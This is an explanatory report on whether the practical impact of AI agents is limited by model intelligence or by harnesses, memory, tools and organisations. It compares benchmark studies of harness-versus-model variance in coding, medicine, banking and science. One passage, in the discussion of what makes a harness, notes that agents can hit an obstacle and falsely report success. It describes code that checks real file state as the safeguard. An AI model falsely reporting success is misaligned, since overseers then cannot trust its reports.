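# What limits the practical impact of AI: model intelligence, or memory, tools, orchestration and integration?

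## What does it mean to say that something other than intelligence limits AI?

An AI system that does office work combines a model, which is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text, with a layer of ordinary software. The software chooses what text the model receives, carries out the searches and commands the model requests, and stops the process at some point. People supply the documents, the permissions and a description of what they want. Work can fail because of the model, the software or what people supply. Researchers and companies disagree about which of these explains most of the gap between what models do on tests and what they achieve in practice.

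Many people think models already reason well enough to do much of the work people want to hand over. They think AI's impact is limited because agents forget, agents cannot reach the right data, developers coordinate them crudely, and companies change slowly. Others answer that models still lack judgement and cannot learn on the job, and that better software would not fix those faults. Both sides use words such as "agent", "memory" and "bottleneck" loosely, so it helps to look first at what happens when an agent does a small task.

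### How an agent does a piece of office work

Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), describes a bare model as answering one prompt and stopping, with no memory between calls. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The harness is the software that runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes almost the same procedure for Claude Code, a rival product, and nothing in the procedure is specific to programming.

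Suppose a finance manager asks an agent which department overspent its travel budget last quarter, and wants a one-page note for the board.

1. The harness builds the input. It joins its standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the working environment (such as the current folder) and the manager's request. It then has the text converted into tokens, the numbered fragments of words that a model reads.
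2. The model answers. Its answer is either a message for the manager or a tool call, which is a structured request that software carries out. Here the model requests a search of the shared drive for "travel budget".
3. The harness runs the tool, if its settings allow that. If they do not, the model receives a rejection message in place of a result, and it usually tries another route or reports that it cannot go on.
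4. The result returns. The harness adds the list of files to the input and calls the model again. The model now has two budget files in view, opens one, and then queries the expense system. Each of these actions takes another pass through steps 2 to 4.
5. The loop ends. Once the model has saved the note, it produces a message without a tool call, and control goes back to the manager. A developer can also set a cap on the number of rounds or on the money spent, and the harness then stops the agent at the cap.

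A simple question may take one or two rounds, while a complex programming task can take dozens of tool calls. The input grows with each call because the harness sends the history again. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window, and Bolin notes that an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can use it up. The harness usually handles this through compaction, which replaces the long record with a shorter summary so the agent can continue.

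Anthropic warns developers that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises them to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. If the finance manager had said at the start that the board wants trade fairs left out of the total, a summary forty steps later could drop that instruction. The note would then be wrong even though the model had reasoned correctly at every step.

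Memory is any means by which information survives beyond one context window or one session. In most agents it consists of stored text, such as a note that the board dislikes pie charts, which the harness retrieves and puts back into the input. Continual learning is something stronger, a lasting improvement from experience after a model has been put to use, such as getting better at writing for boards after fifty attempts. Orchestration is dividing, ordering and checking work across many model calls or several agents. In Claude Code, for instance, a main agent can hand a subtask to a second agent, which starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response.

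The word "harness" has a narrow and a broad sense. Some engineers use it only for the part that runs the loop, and call the instructions and tool descriptions the "scaffold". Product makers usually mean everything except the model. Anthropic, for example, writes that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The broad sense suits this dispute better, since the question is how much depends on the model and how much on what surrounds it.

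*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) tries to make the broad use exact with four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context window, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot perceive or change anything outside its context window, and without context management it becomes brittle on long tasks. De Macedo intends the control for cases where an agent hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. Ordinary code that checks the real state of the files is a stronger safeguard against this than asking the model to be honest.

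### Three claims that people run together

Imagine that the finance manager's note comes back wrong. It compares spending with a draft budget instead of the budget that the board approved.

Perhaps the approval was in an email that the company was willing to let the agent read, but nobody had connected the mail system. Or perhaps the search tool returned only the first few files. Faults like these support the harness claim, that the software around the model (the harness) limits what an agent achieves. If the claim is right, the same model will do markedly better in a better harness, and experimenters can test this by changing the harness and keeping the model.

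The organisation claim is that an organisation can limit what even a capable agent achieves. Whatever its harness, an agent cannot find the approved budget if nobody recorded which version the board approved, or if the security department forbids access to mail. Even a correct note saves little time if three managers must still check it by hand. The remedy is complementary investment, not a software update: the organisation must spend on the data, processes, skills and reorganisation that a technology needs before it produces benefits.

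Alternatively, the agent may have had both files and the email but used the draft anyway. It may have made the same mistake last quarter, been corrected, and learned nothing from the correction. The model claim is that failures like these, in the model's own judgement and ability to learn, limit the work.

Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others. A company that gets nothing from its AI subscriptions is evidence for the organisation claim only if the agents it bought could have done the work. Public statements tend to mix the claims together. According to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, OpenAI and Microsoft both argue that users, not models, are the bottleneck, which leaves out the harness.

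People also use the word "intelligence" differently. Those who say models are intelligent enough usually mean that they can solve hard, well-posed problems, while those who disagree often also count knowing what matters, when to ask and when to stop. A model can be strong in the first sense and weak in these other abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in the weekly newsletter *AI #197*, judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and continued to use mostly an Anthropic model. This is one heavy user's impression, but a better harness would not obviously remove the difference between the models.

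### The olympiad problem and the board presentation

The best short case for the harness and organisation claims is a contrast in *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google had just matched gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet companies still found it hard to make agents do fairly simple office work.

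One olympiad problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered. The problem statement contains everything a solver needs, and a marker can check the answer. By contrast, a good response to "Write a slide deck for a board presentation" depends on the company's strategy, how long its cash will last, what the board said last time and which subjects to avoid. Some of that information is in documents, some in inboxes, and some only in people's heads.

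The essay calls the remaining uncertainty about what the requester wants the "specification gap". A model fills the gap with general knowledge and whatever local documents it has, and guesses the rest. In the essay's thought experiment, a model ten times smarter but with the same limited context would probably produce a slightly better deck, but not a great one. On this basis, the essay sorts work into easy targets, such as mathematics and coding, and hard ones, such as sales, compliance and most corporate workflows, where requirements shift and verification is slow.

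The tiling problem was the only one at that olympiad that the models failed to solve. The writer uses this to clarify the argument. If a solver has the complete problem statement and still fails, the cause must be its reasoning or its tools.

The thought experiment is weaker than it looks because it assumes a fixed context. A reader of the essay objected that people also receive vague requests, but they infer what is missing and improve their drafts with feedback. According to this reader, a model often stays below the human level after several rounds of the same feedback. If so, part of what looks like missing context is the model's inability to get and use context, which supports the claim that model intelligence is the limit.

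The same contrast runs through the best-known measure of progress in agents, the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long skilled humans take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR had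 already warned in May that its existing tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most importantly, METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, as an olympiad problem is. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

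Horizons are much shorter in data from work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the extrapolations are not METR's own measurements. The ratios also do not show the cause of the gap. Real work could be harder for agents because information is missing or because the work calls for more judgement.

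METR's November update gives more direct evidence about judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failed designs are ambiguous evidence, because knowing what METR's staff would find useful takes some local knowledge. The philosophy result is harder to explain by missing context, because most of what a reader needs to judge an argument is on the page.

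### What makes something a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would raise the result most if the other factors stayed the same. A factor can therefore be essential without being a bottleneck. For example, the travel note needs a model that can subtract, but a model that was better at subtraction would not improve the note.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the note comes out right only if the agent has the right information (probability 0.6), its tools work (0.9) and its reasoning is sound (0.95). If we assume for now that the three are independent, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities.

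| Change | Information | Tools | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Perfect reasoning | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 54% |
| Perfect tools | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 57% |
| Better information | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 77% |

Information is the bottleneck in the table, where improving it adds about 26 percentage points to success and perfect reasoning adds under 3. Most of that difference arises because information has more room to improve. It rises by 0.30, while reasoning can rise by only 0.05. If information also rose by only 0.05, success would be about 56%, not far above the 54% from perfect reasoning. Anyone who names a bottleneck should therefore also say how large an improvement is feasible and what it would cost.

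The answer also depends on the length of the work. If the model has a 0.95 chance of reasoning soundly at each step, and the note takes ten independent steps, its chance of getting through all ten is about 0.60. Reasoning then limits the result as much as information does, even though the model and the documents are the same.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the factors are independent, because a better model is also better at finding information. It detects that there are two budget files, searches for the approval, and messages the manager if the search turns up nothing. If a new model raises reasoning from 0.95 to 0.98 and, in this way, raises information from 0.60 to 0.75, success rises from 51% to 66%. If information had stayed at 0.60, success would have risen only to 53%, so nearly all of the gain from the better model comes through the factor labelled "information".

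In symbols, let success be S = I × T × R, for information, tools and reasoning, and let m stand for the quality of the model. If all three factors depend on m, the full effect of a better model is

dS/dm = T·R·(dI/dm) + I·R·(dT/dm) + I·T·(dR/dm).

The argument that smarter models would barely help includes only the last term. Giving two models the same complete set of documents also measures only that term. Putting two models in the same harness and letting each search for itself measures all three, so two careful studies can reach different conclusions about how much the model matters.

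The model also depends on the harness, since it can ask the manager a question only if the harness gives it a way to ask. Anthropic lists a tool for asking questions among Claude Code's built-in tools, but the model still has to judge when to use it. If the only person who knows which budget the board approved has left the company, no improvement in the model will recover the answer.

### From "unhobbling" to "capability overhang"

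"Unhobbling" is the best-known name for the idea that models can do more than their surroundings allow. The term comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay series on the future of AI, which divides progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into more computing power, more efficient algorithms and unhobbling. Aschenbrenner compared early language models to a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. The models' results in mathematics improved sharply when researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

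Aschenbrenner's term "unhobbling" covers more than better harnesses. It includes tools, scaffolds and longer context windows, but also training on human feedback, which changes the model itself. He thought the need for more unhobbling was much of what held back commercial uses in 2024.

One was onboarding. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 was like a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier and had read none of the company's documents or messages. Another was using a computer the way a person does. The last was letting models work on a problem for the equivalent of months instead of minutes. He expected this to require a new kind of training, because the internet holds few records of anyone's complete reasoning over a month of work. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker". He added that companies might take longer to fit the intermediate systems into their workflows than developers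 would take to build that worker, an idea that recurs in later forecasts.

He also used the word "overhang" for ability that developers could release by letting models think for longer. In 2026 OpenAI applied the word to users instead. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report addressed to governments, defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), which OpenAI published the same month, defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. These definitions measure different things, since a firm can use the most advanced features every day and capture little value, while a single well-chosen question can be worth a great deal.

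OpenAI found that among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working out its answer) as the median user. Among active users of its enterprise product, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model. OpenAI calls the comparison of token use an imperfect proxy, and the problem is fairly serious, because a person with easy questions needs few reasoning tokens and may not be missing anything.

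The size of the gap also depends on what the tools can do, which is uncertain too. OpenAI cites as evidence of ability GDPval, its own test of 1,320 work tasks, on which models matched industry experts about 70% of the time. To the extent that such tests give models the information they need, the gap between test scores and everyday use reflects missing context and poor judgement as well as users' habits.

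The term still spread quickly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that it had kept coming up at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fidji Simo wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, which set out OpenAI's product plans, that "raw intelligence won't be enough". The technology analyst Benedict Evans was sceptical. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he argued that if most users open ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most and cannot think of anything to do with it on an average day, it has not changed their lives. Such limited use could equally mean that the product does too little or that people have yet to learn how to use it.

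By September, the word "overhang" had entered the debate about slowing AI development. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the leading laboratories might be sincere in calling for a slower pace, but pointed out that it would also give them time to reduce the overhangs their own advances had created.

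## How much of an agent's performance comes from the software around the model?

In 2026, several groups each ran a set of models in a set of harnesses to see whether changing the model or the harness affected scores more. One group found that scores varied nearly eight times as much across harnesses as across models, while another found that the harness hardly affected success. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, harnesses and tasks they chose.

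Both groups used benchmarks derived from SWE-bench, which is built from real open-source software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch works.

### The case that the harness matters more

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when leading models of similar ability do long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. The paper calls this the Binding Constraint Thesis. The thesis does not cover short tasks or comparisons between a strong model and a much weaker one.

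Some of the evidence comes from public results on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. In one standard harness, the software around the model, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points, or about twice that range. However, different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, and the scores do not show which features helped.

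The theoretical argument comes from control engineering, in which a controller measures the state of a system and corrects it. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at a steady temperature by switching a heater on and off. Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as the controller, like the thermostat, and the model as the part it controls, like the heater. Because the model receives only what the harness sends it, they say the harness determines whether a run keeps moving towards its goal, how fast relevant information drops out of the context window, and how many steps pass before the model is told about an error. A better model makes fewer errors, but they argue that it cannot improve how the system responds to them.

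To test the thesis, the researchers chose three models with almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They built three harnesses and ran each model in all three on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench coding test that people had screened for unclear tasks.

- The minimal harness added every earlier step to the model's input, gave long descriptions of all the tools, never retried a failed tool call, and accepted even an empty patch.
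- The improved harness summarised older steps, retrieved the relevant ones, shortened the tool descriptions and retried failed calls.
- The full harness also checked the work after each step, watched for repeated actions, and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

The scores below are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
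|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Zhang and colleagues report that the average variance in scores across harnesses is 7.8 times the average variance across models. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 52.5, 56.5 and 65.5 in the three harnesses, which gives a mean of 58.17 and a variance of 29.56. The three variances across harnesses average 18.48, and the three across models average 2.37.

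They also split the total variance into three parts. If B(M,H) is the score of model M in harness H, then

Var(B) = Var_M(average of B over harnesses) + Var_H(average of B over models) + interaction.

The first term measures how much models differ in their average score across all the harnesses, and the second measures how much harnesses differ in their average score across all the models. The interaction is the remainder, which arises because some harnesses suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues do not report these shares for their grid, but calculating them from the table gives 87.5% for the harness, 9.5% for the interaction and 3% for the model.

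The models' ranking also changed with the harness. Two models could have swapped places in nine comparisons (three pairs of models across three pairs of harnesses), and they did in six. Three of those six swaps depend on a half-point gap, which is one task in one of the two runs, so the swaps are weaker evidence of the interaction than the ratio is.

The harness seems to have mattered because it helped agents avoid failures seen in the logs. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but then used up their 50 allowed steps, lost track of something important in the long history, or broke another part of the program. The improved harness mostly kept them more focused. The full harness caught failed edits and useless tests before the agent submitted its patch.

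### A larger study in which the harness changes little but the cost

In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite result. The paper mainly repairs the benchmark, fixing or discarding 480 of its 731 tasks and keeping 642. Many of the 480 had rejected correct patches or tested for things the instructions never mentioned. The repairs matter for comparing harnesses because a faulty task can make every agent fail for reasons unrelated to the model or the harness.

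They then ran three models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on all 642 tasks in three harnesses that programmers already use. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single tool for running commands and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
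|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six comparisons between harnesses was statistically significant, with a difference of 1.7 points. Inkling, by contrast, did clearly worse in Pi than in the other two harnesses.

Dan and colleagues scored each attempt as solved or failed, then split the variance in those outcomes by source. The task accounts for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% is variation between attempts that none of these explains.

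The harness did change how many tokens Kimi K3 used for each solved task, from 1.3 million in Pi to 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. Each model also worked in much the same way from one harness to the next. Inkling, for example, always spent between 42% and 51% of its time reading and searching. For all three models, testing the code after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success.

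Zhang and colleagues' ratio, calculated here from the scores Dan and colleagues published, is about 0.22, so on average the scores varied more than four times as much across models as across harnesses. Without Inkling, the weakest model, the ratio is about 0.8. Dan and colleagues do not calculate the ratio themselves.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' shares of variance are closer than they look, because the studies measure different kinds of variance. Zhang and colleagues measure the variance in average scores, and averaging over 100 tasks removes most of the variation between tasks and attempts. Dan and colleagues keep that variation in the total. On their scale, the harness in Zhang and colleagues' study would explain only about 0.7% of the variance in individual outcomes, and the model about 0.02% (both calculated for this report). A share of 0.29% is therefore less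 negligible than it sounds. It is more useful to compare the harness with the model within each study than to compare shares between studies.

A plainer comparison uses averages, again calculated from the published scores.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best harness, averaged over models | 53.2% to 63.2% | 92.2% to 95.2% |
| Weakest to strongest model, averaged over harnesses | 57.2% to 59.0% | 88.5% to 97.1% |

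The second row mostly reflects how the researchers chose their models. Zhang and colleagues picked three with leaderboard scores of 44.6, 45.3 and 45.4, so the models had little room to differ. That choice is fair for a thesis about comparable models, and it matches the position of a company choosing between the leading products. But the 7.8 applies to a choice among near-equals and does not show that models matter little in general. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the leaderboard scores they used to match the models depend on harnesses. Dan and colleagues included one model that was clearly weaker than the other two, and it accounts for most of their variance across models.

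The result in the first row is partly due to how bare the minimal harness was. With only the improved and full harnesses included, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3, which is still well above 1. The products in the later study had all been through months or years of use, and each already avoided the worst mistakes. Simplicity alone does not seem to be the problem, because mini-swe-agent is also very simple and the two stronger models did well in it.

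The limits on each run also differed. The earlier study allowed 50 steps, so a harness that wasted steps completed fewer tasks. The later one allowed 50 minutes and any number of steps, with a context window of a million tokens. An agent could therefore waste steps and still succeed, which is probably one reason the harness affected the cost but not the score.

Scores near the ceiling also hide differences between harnesses, because a model that already solves 96% of tasks can gain at most four points from a better one. In the later study, the average failure rate was 7.8% in the worst harness and 4.8% in the best, a cut of almost two-fifths, compared with about a fifth in the earlier study. Most of the later cut comes from Inkling, though. For the two stronger models, the variances behind the ratio of 0.8 are so small that chance alone could produce them, so the ratio is weak evidence either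 way.

Finally, 91 of the 100 tasks in the earlier study would take a programmer less than an hour, according to the benchmark's labels. The thesis is about long tasks, where errors have more time to build up, so neither study tests it under the conditions where it should hold best.

### Medicine, banking and science

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran the most balanced experiment of this kind. They tested five downloadable models in each of five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran every pair three times on 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four types of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

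The ratio divides the average variance across harnesses by the average variance across models. The first is the harness's own effect plus the interaction between harness and model, and the second is the model's own effect plus the same interaction. In the grid of Zhang and colleagues, 18.48 is 16.67 plus 1.81, and 2.37 is 0.56 plus 1.81. The ratio is therefore above 1 exactly when the harness's own effect is larger than the model's. A large interaction pulls the ratio towards 1, so a ratio near 1 can mean that the pairing of harness and model matters more than either part.

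By this measure the model mattered more than the harness in all four types of task. The ratio ran from 0.18 for clinical calculations to 0.64 for memory tasks, in which the agent answered a question about a patient from records of 70 to 100 conversations, too long for one context window. When Wang and colleagues counted only their three main models, the ratio for memory tasks rose to 1.45, the only case where the harness mattered more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 36% of these questions correctly in the worst harness and 80% in the best. In the best harness the three models scored within eight points of one another, because a good way of finding old information made up for much of the difference between them.

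On the calculation and memory tasks, the choice of harness affected whether the agent submitted an answer more than how good the answer was. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, scores on the questions that every harness answered were 2 to 6 points apart, while the rate of answering differed by as much as 54 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour limit on 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks.

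Wang and colleagues then built a harness whose features they could switch off one at a time. They gave it a small input limit so that it would need summaries of old steps. Without those summaries, the success rate of the model Qwen3.6 on long web browser tasks fell from 44% to 5%, because the history no longer fitted within the limit. Removing the running plan lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the same tasks by 18 points but made no difference to Qwen3.6's. With their normal limits, however, the commercial harnesses needed summaries in only 2% to 5% of attempts.

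*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on office work and is closer to the test the thesis calls for. It contains 100 tasks collected from investment bankers, such as building a spreadsheet that values a company. The tasks took bankers five hours on average. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which are fairly close in ability, in three finished harnesses and scored the results against detailed checklists.

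| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 56.7 |

Changing the harness changed Claude's score by 0.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.2. The ratio of about 0.21 (calculated here) counts against the thesis for long tasks and comparable models, although two models are a small sample. The harness had more effect on time, as in SWE-Bench Pro V2. GPT-5.2 took almost 30 minutes per task in OpenHands and about 16 in OpenCode.

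Scores did improve significantly when Lau and colleagues gave the models the conventions that an experienced banker would know, and then guidance on layout. A harness could supply this information, but only if somebody at the bank wrote it down. Other faults seem to come from the model itself. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both typed most of the key values into their spreadsheets as fixed numbers instead of formulas, which bankers consider unacceptable.

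The strongest evidence for the importance of the model comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific problems such as identifying a molecule from its spectra. Each model's reasoning ability, estimated beforehand from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the harness for 1.5%. But the models differed widely, from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025), while the only two harness designs tested were rather similar. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, comparing more similar models across more varied harnesses. The harness's small share shows that switching between two basic loops did not help much, but it is weaker evidence of what a better harness could do.

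### When the best model depends on the harness

For a user who must choose one model and one harness, how well the two work together matters as much as how well either performs on average. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) paired five models with four harnesses on three sets of tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the following numbers of tasks:

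| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands but trails it by 19 in Pi, so someone who tested in only one of these harnesses could choose either model, depending on the harness. Li and colleagues ran each task once, so the five-task lead could be luck, but the 19-task deficit is hard to explain that way. How well a harness performs in this table depends on the model it runs. For these two models, that interaction accounts for about 46% of the variance, the model alone for 42%, and the harness alone for only 13% (calculated here, with rounding).

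Models did not reliably perform best in their maker's own harness. Claude did best in Claude Code on two sets of tasks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it did better in OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex. Spending more did not reliably improve results either. GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task, and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

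One pair of runs shows how a mismatch between model and harness arises. Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In both Pi and openJiuwen, it started the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked the command to quit, so GIMP waited indefinitely.

1. In Pi, commands have no time limit unless the model sets one, and Kimi K3 had not. The command never returned, so the model received no further input and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file.
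2. In openJiuwen, the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout.
3. The model read the report, worked out that the quit command was missing, and found that GIMP had already written the image.
4. It checked the image and finished after 11 minutes.

The model made the repair using the signal from the harness. GPT-6 Astra is less affected by this feature of Pi because it sets its own time limits on more than half of its commands. A different weakness of OpenHands is that it ends a run after several identical failed actions. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit request without the text to insert.

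These cases are evidence against part of Zhang and colleagues' theory. The theory treats recovery from errors as a property of the harness, but Li and colleagues examined 192 responses to failures and found that the model had started 180 of them without a prompt from the harness. A model also shortens the delay before an error is reported to it when it sets a time limit, although the theory attributes that delay to the harness alone. The theory is right that a model cannot react to a failure that is never reported to it.

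In *When Agents Fail*, a separate group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found reversals in model rankings that are harder to attribute to luck, because they ran every task four times. On 45 software tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in Codex but lost by 32% to 63% in OpenCode. How often a run ended normally with gradable output was a poor guide to success. On a set of office tasks that last several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 ended every run normally in Codex but scored 12 out of 100. In the DeepAgents harness, it ended only 53% of runs normally but scored 59.

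These studies publish full grids, so the ratio of harness variance to model variance can be compared across them. The figures in the first row and the two MedicalHarness rows are published, and the rest were calculated for this report.

| Study | Tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Software repair, matched models | 7.8 |
| *When Agents Fail* | Planning with very long inputs | 2.8 |
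| Li and colleagues | Professional workflows | 1.05 |
| *When Agents Fail* | Software repair | 1.0 |
| Li and colleagues | General computer use by command line | 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions about long patient histories | 0.64 |
| *When Agents Fail* | Command-line tasks | 0.48 |
| Dan and colleagues | Software repair | 0.22 |
| Lau and colleagues | Investment banking | 0.21 |
| Wang and colleagues | Clinical calculation | 0.18 |
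| *When Agents Fail* | Service requests over several turns | 0.14 |
| Li and colleagues | Hard command-line tasks | 0.12 |

The 7.8 is an outlier. Most of the ratios are near 1, which fits the thesis that harness variance is "often comparable to or larger than" model variance, or well below 1, which contradicts it. The choice of harness can still matter when the ratio is low. The lowest ratio comes from the same tasks on which Claude and GPT changed places, and it is low because DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at most six of the 63 tasks in any harness, which makes the variance across models very large.

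On tasks with very long inputs, all four models did best in Codex, where MiniMax M3 scored 87%, compared with 13% in Pi. Together with the medical memory results, this suggests that the harness matters most when the agent must keep track of more information than fits comfortably in its context.

### What leaderboards can show

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents on nine benchmarks, some models' scores differ widely depending on the harness, the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-Agent, a harness made for software repair, but 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini had a gap of nearly 48 points.

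These swings show that a model can lose half or more of its performance on a specialised job when it runs in a general-purpose harness. They do not show how much depends on the choice between two harnesses that both suit the job, which is the choice most buyers face. They also come from very few models. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) counted 24 models but only 26 pairs of model and harness in the leaderboard's data for this benchmark, so only two models in their data ran in both harnesses, although Zhang and colleagues list three. Large swings also do not always change rankings, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 22 points in each harness.

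Hardy and colleagues estimated how well such rankings would hold up if someone repeated the evaluation under different conditions. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences, from 0 to 1. On the nine benchmarks, it was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone.

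Adding tasks does little to close this gap. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models becomes

V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / h),

where V_model is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V_interaction is the variance due to how well models and harnesses fit together, and h is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, one harness gives a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks there are, while four harnesses give 0.8. On the leaderboard's real data, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. For the least reliable benchmark, a test of agents that use websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

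When Hardy and colleagues pooled all nine benchmarks, they could not tell whether lasting differences were larger between models or between harnesses; the odds were about even. But they found an 84% probability that the harness has more influence than the model on which particular tasks an agent solves. Two harnesses with the same overall score can therefore succeed on different tasks. A company buying a finished agent can put some trust in a ranking of complete systems, at least for similar tasks, but one choosing a model for its own harness would have to test the candidates in that harness.

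## How far does the lack of lasting memory limit what agents can do?

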